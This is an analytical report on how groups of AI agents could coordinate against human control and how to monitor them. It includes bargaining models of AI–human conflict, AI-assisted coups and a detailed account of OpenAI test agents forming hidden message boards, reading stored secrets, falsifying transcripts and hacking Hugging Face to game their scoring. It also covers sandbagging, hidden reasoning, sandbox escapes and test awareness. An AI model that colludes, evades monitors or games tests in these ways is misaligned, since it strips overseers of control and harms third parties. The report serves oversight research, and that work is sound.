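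The argument for peace fails if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. Let $p_A$ be the AI systems' estimate of their own chance and $p_H$ people's estimate of that same chance. A deal that both prefer to war can exist only if

$$p_A - p_H < \frac{d}{1-d}$$

With $d$ at 20%, the two sides can still reach an agreement if their estimates differ by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI systems think they have a 60% chance of winning and people think the AI systems' chance is 30%. The AI systems will then demand at least 0.48 and people at least 0.56, which adds up to 1.04 when there is only 1 to divide.

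Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree widely about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People may refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent, and each side would have reasons to bluff. Well-publicized shutdown drills could reduce the disagreement by showing both sides which systems people can do without.

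Deals can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the two sides must divide one unit of resources now and another in ten years, and a war now would settle both divisions but destroy a fifth of each unit. The AI systems have a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance later. By fighting now, people can expect 0.72 from each division, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now and 0.28 later, because by then the AI systems could expect 0.72 from a war. That adds up to at most 1.28, so people do better by attacking now.

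The AI systems would gain by promising to ask for less later, but nobody could enforce the promise. In this example, a cap on AI capabilities that kept the systems' later chance of winning below 70% would remove people's reason to attack. Goldstein recommends such caps, along with better measurement of what AI systems can do.

He also argues that an off-switch would be unusually hard to bargain over, because whichever side gave way, whether AI systems by accepting it or people by giving it up, would be weaker in every later dispute. Governments therefore have good reason to install and test off-switches while they can do so without anyone's agreement.

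### Reasons to think people could still stop them

AI systems run on computers that are located in some country and use its electricity. A government that controls the territory, the power supply and the sale of advanced chips can shut agents down without their cooperation, whatever they have agreed among themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that any current group of agents is close to prepotence.

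The argument is weaker if agents also run the electricity grid, or if hospitals depend on the same data centers. And a government can cut the power only in its own territory, so it would need other governments' help to stop a group spread across many countries.

Groups of AI systems may also lack a common aim, like the agents in Anthropic's software conflict. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, but Anderson notes that they kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their evaluation. He expects later swarms to have more ambitious goals, since agents that need more resources have more reason to recruit others. Repeated crackdowns might also leave only the most covert and persistent swarms. He admits that the attack gives mixed evidence for this.

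Conflicting aims among AI systems make Goldstein's scenario less likely, because an AI side that can't stay united can't bargain or fight well. They matter much less for a machine economy or for gradual disempowerment, because companies can compete fiercely and still collectively leave people with nothing to trade.

People can also keep alternatives to AI, and can often do so cheaply. The hypothetical benefits agency could keep the 400 clerks it needs by training 80 people a year. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help if one provider failed or made demands, but it would help less if all the providers' models had the same weakness.

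Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such precautions would last, because firms that keep people closely involved may lose business to firms that don't. A benefits agency has no competitors, so it faces less of this pressure, but a finance minister may still see cutting 400 clerks with little to do as an easy way to save money.

### A small group of people using AI

People who control AI may pose a more immediate danger. Rulers today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power without that cooperation, even in an established democracy.

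The report describes three ways a coup could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could have its AI workers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached military systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or take over a state's military robots by hacking. After such a coup, strikes might achieve nothing, because AI systems could replace the strikers.

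There is a good case that a coup by people using AI is a nearer danger than a group of AI systems acting for itself. Plotters need AI systems that follow orders, which developers already work hard to produce, while a group acting for itself would have to form a common aim and keep its agreements. But a coup would also require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when Forethought published the report, and two of the three routes to a coup require governments or armies to have put AI in key positions.

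By the strict definition, the AI behind a successful coup wouldn't be prepotent as long as the new ruler could switch it off and so reverse its effects, though this might make little difference to everyone else. Forethought also points out that the plotters might be wrong about their own systems. An AI that only appeared loyal could help them seize power and later take it from them.

Protecting a state against rogue agents can make a coup easier. An official who controls all of a government's AI systems could stop a dangerous group within minutes, but might also be able to turn those systems against the government. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Separating the power to halt agents from the power to command them could help meet both aims. Several bodies could each have the right to halt a service's agents, and restarting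 them or changing their orders could require every body's consent. False alarms would then interrupt services more often, so the arrangement would work only where people could do without the agents for a while.

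## Monitoring groups of agents in use

People can stop a group of agents only if somebody notices that the agents are acting together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended, although it had received three warnings before then.

Most monitoring follows one agent at a time, and Anderson knows of no current protocol that does otherwise. He cites work by Makins and colleagues in which such monitoring failed when an attacker split a harmful task among several agents. One agent's record may look harmless, or like an ordinary case of cheating on a test, even when hundreds of other agents are helping it.

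### What to watch and what to record

Some evidence appears only when a monitor compares agents with one another. The table lists five such signs, along with the records needed to detect each one and a harmless cause the monitor would have to rule out.

| Sign | Records needed | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate with new partners | Sender, recipient, time and text of every message, including notes left in any service that agents can write to | A new shared project |
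| Agents use a common store of information | Every reading and writing of shared files and memory, with copies of deleted entries | Ordinary teamwork |
| Many agents suddenly act alike | The time of each action, and a record of how isolated copies behave in the same situation | One model reacting to one event |
| Agents divide up work that nobody assigned | Each agent's original instructions, to compare with what it does | An orchestrator that gave out the work |
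| Agents pool resources | Each agent's use of accounts, passwords and computing budget | An account that the firm meant them to share |

Messages are easiest to judge when agents aren't supposed to talk. OpenAI meant its test agents to work in isolation, so even one message between two of them showed that something had gone wrong. In a firm whose agents exchange thousands of messages a day, the monitor has to look for a change in the pattern, such as one agent starting to instruct hundreds of others. Studying every pair separately would be impractical, because 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs.

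Shared stores can connect agents that never run at the same time. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. A monitor that deleted an agent's records when the agent finished would have missed the connection.

Sudden similarity in agents' behavior is harder to interpret because copies of one model often act alike without contact. The synergy measure might eventually help distinguish this from similarity that results from contact, but it isn't yet reliable for a single group.

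Pooled resources are hard to trace if agents share accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the company's research agents shared one login for the internal service that became their message board. A record of that login would show that somebody had used the service, but not which agent.

The records also have to be out of the agents' reach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

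### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents began to communicate during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal service for software packages, asking any other agent to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and started to write their own. Before the attack, OpenAI had three chances to notice what was happening.

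| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not lead to a wider response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to test agents that were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
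| July 5 | Heavy use by agents had knocked out the shared service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7 |

On July 8, agents set up a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened over the next five days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

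OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks are impossible because the named flaw can't be used this way. An agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

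About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they were active from July 11 to July 13. Around 95% of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why.

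Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal systems. The company found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

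### Why the warnings led to no action

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about what its staff knew. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. Anderson wrote that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, but the company's account shows that some staff had seen the board in May and June.

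The July response also addressed only part of the problem. The security team fixed the flaw that had let agents take control of the service and removed the shared login. Both repairs were sensible, but the agents were still inclined to look for one another, and a new board appeared within three days. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so a security team may repair the damage and leave the behavior for someone else to address.

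OpenAI had software that could have read the agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company had used the software mainly on internal coding agents and many of its training runs. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.

OpenAI accepts more blame in its blog post than in its full technical report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that the company wrote in the post that the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the report only that they "could" have.

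A monitor that compared agents would have had ample evidence to detect. On July 11, the share of the board's agents working on the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. This sudden similarity was very clear, but it came too late to prevent the attack. The messages of July 8 would have given more than two days' warning.

### What the agents gained by pooling their work

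Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The best example is how the agents learned about the program that scored the test. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never observe its own scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, and later agents used it. More time would not have helped a single agent do this, so it is a good candidate for a collective capability.

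The agents also took risks for one another. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the agents recruited volunteers that had little computing budget left or believed they had already failed. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that its sacrifice was "rational."

Work could also continue after an agent ran out of budget. The agent that started the new board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and for a time it sent about one in ten of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer, although OpenAI had given it no authority over any of them.

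The agents' achievements were limited. They duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. By July 13, they still had not found a general way to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. No one has published a comparison with the same number of agents working in isolation, so there is no reliable estimate of how much communication helped.

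The agents' main problem, a check on how they had obtained their flags, also did not exist. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would make this check, which OpenAI's version did not. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it. Pooling their work gave them far more labor, but it did not correct a mistake they shared.

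### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove confidential information from their findings. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of its safeguards and response. Almost everything known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

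The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to detect.

Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that people took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies from these agents but could not rule them out. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. In an investigation, this would also reduce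 the risk that the analyst model justifies the agents' actions in the same way the agents do.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Detecting sudden similarity as it happens would require accurate times from the start.

### Two readings of the incident

Cotra sees the incident as a warning that people could lose control to a group of agents. Writing for herself rather than for METR, she compared it with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or read answer files, and judged it more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents first establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, which she thought they would probably be able to do within six months. They then compromise the company's monitoring and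 recruit newer models, while the company hands over more and more of its work to them. The agents in July made little effort to deceive people, but Cotra fears that later ones might leave much less evidence.

On a narrower reading, the agents were trying to get a passing score and too few safeguards restrained them. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI later found in tests that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

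The agents' stated motives mostly support the narrower reading. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it. But 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

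Other evidence suggests that the incident was not peculiar to one test. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that the message board began among models in training, which were not taking a hacking test. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring for a large group than for one agent. Suppose safeguards cut each agent's chance of starting a message board from 1% to 0.01%. In a run of 10,000 agents, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of them started a board. The same safeguards would probably make other agents less willing to join, so the board might stay small.

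The two readings are compatible. Agents with a narrow goal took over systems, recruited others and carried on after OpenAI erased their board. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. But the narrow goal limits the incident's relevance to Cotra's scenario, because agents pursuing a test score have no obvious reason to stay hidden in a company once the test is over.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

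Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend toward more ambitious goals, partly because of recruitment and partly because of which swarms survive a crackdown. He adds, more tentatively, that goals could shift within a swarm. If its agents occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals should spread best, because the agents that hold them try hardest to win influence.

The incident supports parts of this argument. The agents looked for help mainly after they got stuck, as Anderson's account of recruitment predicts. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and in the first message in May, an agent asked only for a missing file. So agents can come together because they need help, even if they have no ambition.

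The agents' methods became much more ambitious, but there is little sign that their final goal grew beyond passing the test. On the first night, most messages on the new board were about solving the tasks. By July 10, most were about tricking the scoring program, and by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% concerned Hugging Face. Anderson also cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. He suspects this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

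The argument about survival has the most direct support, because agents set up a new board soon after OpenAI erased the old one. OpenAI's account suggests that training was one reason. The model behind the new board had trained while the old one existed, and serious forms of unauthorized communication rose sharply in one of its training runs. Descriptions of the incident will probably also appear in future models' training data. But a swarm can persist without being ambitious, and one that used few resources and disturbed nobody might survive longer than one that tried to take over a company.

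Tracking what agents ask one another for may be more useful to a monitor than guessing at their final goals. If agents shift from asking for help with a task to asking for accounts, computing power and general access, that would be worth investigating whatever their goals are.

### Audits

People have long experience of detecting secret cooperation between firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how the methods used against cartels might work on AI agents. Most of its suggestions have not yet been put into practice.

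An audit is a detailed examination of records after the event. For agents, auditors could reconstruct which agent said what, replay an episode with one thing changed, or cut off communication to see whether the agents still acted together. This could uncover a hidden agreement and show how it worked. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some agents at random as well as those that a monitor has flagged, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked.

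Random audits are likely to miss a group of agents until it has grown large. Suppose that 30,000 agents are taking a test and 53 of them have used a message board. An auditor who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 16% chance of seeing at least one from those 53 agents. Once 1,200 agents have joined, the chance is 98%. The auditor would need to read about 1,700 transcripts to have a 95% chance at the earlier stage.

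Thorough audits are expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, although a simple search for signs of contact would cost far less. Their audit is also the best evidence that such audits can succeed, since it identified coordinators and traced nearly every message to its author. But it took place after the attack, in a company that controlled all the agents and agreed to share its records. If the agents had belonged to several firms, privacy rules and trade secrets could have kept an auditor from seeing both sides of a conversation.

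Even a good audit may not settle who is responsible, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. If hundreds of agents each contribute a small step, an auditor may be able to show what the group did without being able to blame any one agent, developer or training decision.

### Market monitoring

Regulators also monitor markets continuously for suspicious patterns. In electricity markets, they look for prices that move unusually close together and for producers that hold back capacity at the same time. Some programs that search for rigged bids still work when only some of the bidders are colluding. A similar system could monitor the prices, bids and output of AI agents. Agents might gain bargaining power by stopping work together, and this system would be well suited to detecting that, because the output data would show the drop even if the agents never exchanged a message.

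The method needs less data than a full audit, but its users need a good idea of what honest behavior looks like. Regulators of an electricity market have years of prices to compare, while a new kind of agent market may have no such baseline.

Similarity is weak evidence of collusion when the agents share a model. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 agents gave their branches of code the same name without coordinating, and a program that looked for matching choices would have flagged them. Such a program might also flag delivery agents that share traffic reports, which is desirable cooperation. An operator that punishes every case of coordination may stop useful teamwork too, but if it punishes very few, agents may learn to escape notice by adding small random differences to their prices.

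Regulators use these screens on human firms, and researchers have tested related ideas on simple pricing programs. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which programs learned to keep prices high. Penalizing any program whose price rose above the market average sharply reduced collusion, and large penalties almost eliminated it. The result is encouraging but may not carry over to language-model agents, because these programs were much simpler and could not talk to one another.

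### Leniency and whistleblowing

Cartels also break down when a member reports the others. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but one of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving AI agents a similar choice. The first agent to report a collusive agreement and hand over its records would escape any penalty, and agents that reported later would gain less.

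Offering agents leniency or a reward for reporting collusion could reveal agreements that leave no trace in prices or messages. Whether an agent would report depends on what it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose a cartel earns an agent an extra 10 in each round and has a 90% chance of continuing to the next. Staying in is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100, so a reward of 40 for reporting isn't enough. If a monitor also has a 20% chance of breaking up the cartel after each round, the chance that it continues falls to 72%, and staying in is worth only about 36, so the same reward would be enough. Leniency therefore works best alongside monitoring that agents believe could break up the cartel.

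An operator could also use whistleblower agents, which would earn rewards for spotting collusion by others. Either system would cost money for rewards and for checking reports. Agents might make false accusations against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Copying is another problem, because an operator can replace a guilty agent with a fresh copy that has no record, whereas a firm that has confessed is still the same firm next year. An agent also can't confess to collusion it hasn't detected, such as a habit of keeping prices high that it learned in training.

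The July incident gives little reason to hope that agents will report one another without being asked. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, but none did. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. At least one raised the alarm on the message board instead.

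OpenAI found that some agents refused to join the attack after recognizing it as unethical. Another agent took part in the attack but vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, because it thought this would probably be unwanted contact or manipulation. This suggests that some agents might have given a warning if they had been given a clear reporting channel and told to use it. This would be easy to test by placing agents among others that are breaking the rules and comparing how many report it with and without such a channel. For now, leniency and whistleblowing schemes for AI agents exist almost entirely as proposals.

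### Readable communication

All these methods are easier if people can read what agents write to one another. The messages on OpenAI's board were mostly in abbreviated English. In their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, the agents often described very frankly what they were doing.

Messages were sometimes hard to understand even when the words were readable. In the first message on the new board, an agent reported little more than that it had found "no consumer" and was seeking ideas. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, probably because they ran similar models on similar tasks, while the investigators needed a lot of context. The agents also sent files, most of them compressed. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 and could decode 4,489.

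OpenAI has tested chain-of-thought monitoring on records of the incident. It reports that its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The result is useful but probably overstates how well the system would do next time, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch behavior like that in the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders had already seen the board and let the test continue.

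Future agents' messages may be harder to understand. Anderson expects training in teams to reward short messages, because agents often have to work within a limit on tokens or turns, and people may not be able to understand very short ones. Punishing agents for suspicious messages could make this worse if they learn to hide their meaning instead of changing their behavior. Researchers have shown that language models can conceal messages in ordinary-looking text. An operator could require agents to write in full sentences on an approved channel and accept that this uses more tokens. But the rule wouldn't cover channels the operator didn't know about, and the agents at OpenAI used several of those.

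### Agent identifiers

A monitor can't map a group if it doesn't know which agent did what. On OpenAI's board, the agents invented their own names. Each name usually referred to the same agent throughout, but on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action.

Some agents responded by signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which model the agent runs, who owns it or what its task is. The system also depended on agents checking the signatures, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking it.

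To be useful to a monitor, an identifier would have to come from the operator or a regulator and link each instance to its model, owner, instructions and any agent that created it. This would make it much easier to trace an action to someone who could be held responsible. It would also raise the question of how much an agent can change before it counts as a new one, which Idowu and colleagues consider unresolved. A developer whose agent had a bad record could alter its parameters by 1% and release it under a new name. Recording misconduct against the owner as well as the agent would reduce the benefit of doing this.

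Identifiers can also help agents collude, because agents can more easily keep agreements with partners they recognize. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents names that change over time. An operator could keep a permanent identifier for the monitor and show other agents only the temporary name. The agents' own signatures show that some kind of identifier is practical, but a permanent official identity for every agent is still a proposal.

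### Markets built for monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside "sandbox economies," where market rules govern every transaction and people can audit the records. Agents would build reputations, and overseers would watch for risks that come from the group as a whole.

The term "sandbox economy" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which defines it as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside it and events in the outside world can affect each other. A sealed economy would be safest but of little use, since its agents could do nothing for anyone outside. A partly open one would have a limited number of crossing points, which a monitor could concentrate on. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, the rules would need to be in place before trading began.

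The market could solve several practical problems by issuing identifiers, recording every exchange and keeping the times accurate. It could also watch for a general ability that the group has but no single agent does, as in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis. But *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, lists detecting such an ability as a future addition to its monitoring system. Copied identities would cause the same trouble for reputations as for other penalties.

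No one has yet shown that a sandbox economy can contain a large group of capable agents. OpenAI's test environment was simpler, and the company meant to keep its agents apart from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. A sandbox economy would have to let agents communicate and trade, so its monitors could not treat every message as a sign of trouble.

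## Setting warning thresholds and acting on them

A warning threshold defines in advance how much evidence from monitoring is enough to act on. When a measurement reaches the threshold, a named person or body must act. A lower threshold leaves more time to respond but causes more false alarms, each of which may interrupt useful work.

### How early a warning must come

Suppose an assessor has worked out how much of some ability would make a group of agents dangerous. Assume the ability doubles every 3 months, the assessor tests it every 3 months, and people need 6 months to respond, perhaps because they have to train staff or install a substitute.

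In the worst case, the group passes the threshold the day after a test. The assessor finds out 3 months later, and the response takes another 6. The ability doubles three times in those 9 months, so the threshold must sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

$$\frac{T}{D} = 2^{-(\tau + r)/d}$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $D$ the dangerous level, $\tau$ the time between tests, $r$ the response time and $d$ the doubling time. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

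| Case | Doubling time (months) | Time between tests (months) | Response time (months) | Threshold as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Monthly tests | 3 | 1 | 6 | 20% |
| Response prepared in advance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Slower growth | 6 | 3 | 6 | 35% |
| Faster growth | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.6% |

Preparing the response helps more than testing monthly, because the response takes up most of the nine months. Even an organization that controls its own systems may need weeks to respond. In early August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it paused the riskiest tests. AISI could resume most testing about eight weeks later, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests, according to its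 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Google DeepMind allowed for this delay in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (2024). It aimed to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, with tests designed to give warning before a model became dangerous. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a risk report every 3 to 6 months, covering models in use up to 30 days before publication. If an assessor relied only on those reports, the delay could reach 7 months before the response began. With the same doubling and response times, the threshold would have to be about 5% of the dangerous level. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so the delay should usually be shorter.

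The formula needs a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the number of software flaws a group finds in a day, rather than a test score that can't exceed 100%. The dangerous level can also fall while the ability rises. If people become so dependent on the agents that half as much ability would be dangerous nine months from now, the warning threshold has to be one sixteenth of today's dangerous level.

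### When ability jumps

A group of agents can grow suddenly. Suppose a firm increases the number of agents tenfold in an afternoon, and the group's ability also rises tenfold. A group that was just below the one-eighth threshold would then be about 25% above the dangerous level, and the quarterly test would detect this too late. A lower threshold would help only if the assessor knew how large the jump might be.

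Testing before each change that could cause a jump would be safer. An operator that wants to go from 10 agents to about 10,000 could double the number ten times and wait for a test result each time. The operator can then stay at one size for as long as the response takes. If ability grows no faster than the number of agents, it can't more than double between tests. If each new agent makes the others more productive, the steps should be smaller.

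Some behavior appears only when people start using the agents for real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most concerning behavior emerged only afterward. The institute recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. For a group of agents, this would mean monitoring the group in real use for a while at each new size before allowing it to grow further.

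### Why most alarms may be false

Dangerous coordination is probably rare, and even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1% of the groups a monitor watches are coordinating dangerously. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how reliable the test for it is, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

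$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

If 100 of 10,000 groups of AI systems are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless groups, only 90 of its 585 alarms are real. If only one group in a thousand were dangerous, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real at the same error rates.

A second test makes alarms much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But the two tests together would miss 19 dangerous groups instead of 10.

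Two monitors that run the same model may not be independent, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor repeated 80% of the first one's false alarms and confirmed every real one, 90 real alarms would remain among 486, or about 19%, which is hardly better than using one monitor. Monitors from different model families should do better, but the panel of nine judges that was worth only about two independent votes came from seven families. A different kind of test, such as running copies of the flagged agents in isolation, is more likely to be independent.

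Tuning a monitor usually means trading false alarms against missed cases. AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating in its tests to reduce false alarms. It warns that the monitor may still miss cases, so the number of cheating attempts found is a lower bound. False alarms also add up over time. If a monitor checks each harmless group every week, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag about 93% of them at least once in a year.

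### Abilities that tests don't reveal

A threshold can't give warning if agents perform worse in tests than in use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to. The law firm CMS notes in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that there was no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

That month, AISI also published the results of a contest that evaluated ten ways of detecting such underperformance. One team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a gain after training did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is less of a problem for an assessor who only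 wants to know how capable a model is. The method would be harder to use on a group, because a correct example would have to show how the agents should work together.

Monitors also depend on agents leaving evidence of what they do. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI said, as a personal view, that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, but expected this to become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

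*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in that research GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, even when a strong student would need about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning would have nothing to read in such cases.

AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes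 that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a detector's 90% success rate measured on last year's models may not hold for newer ones.

### Agents that recognize a test

AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so this figure does not show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

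Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, it counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An assessor would need to know both to correct a threshold.

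A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. Good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

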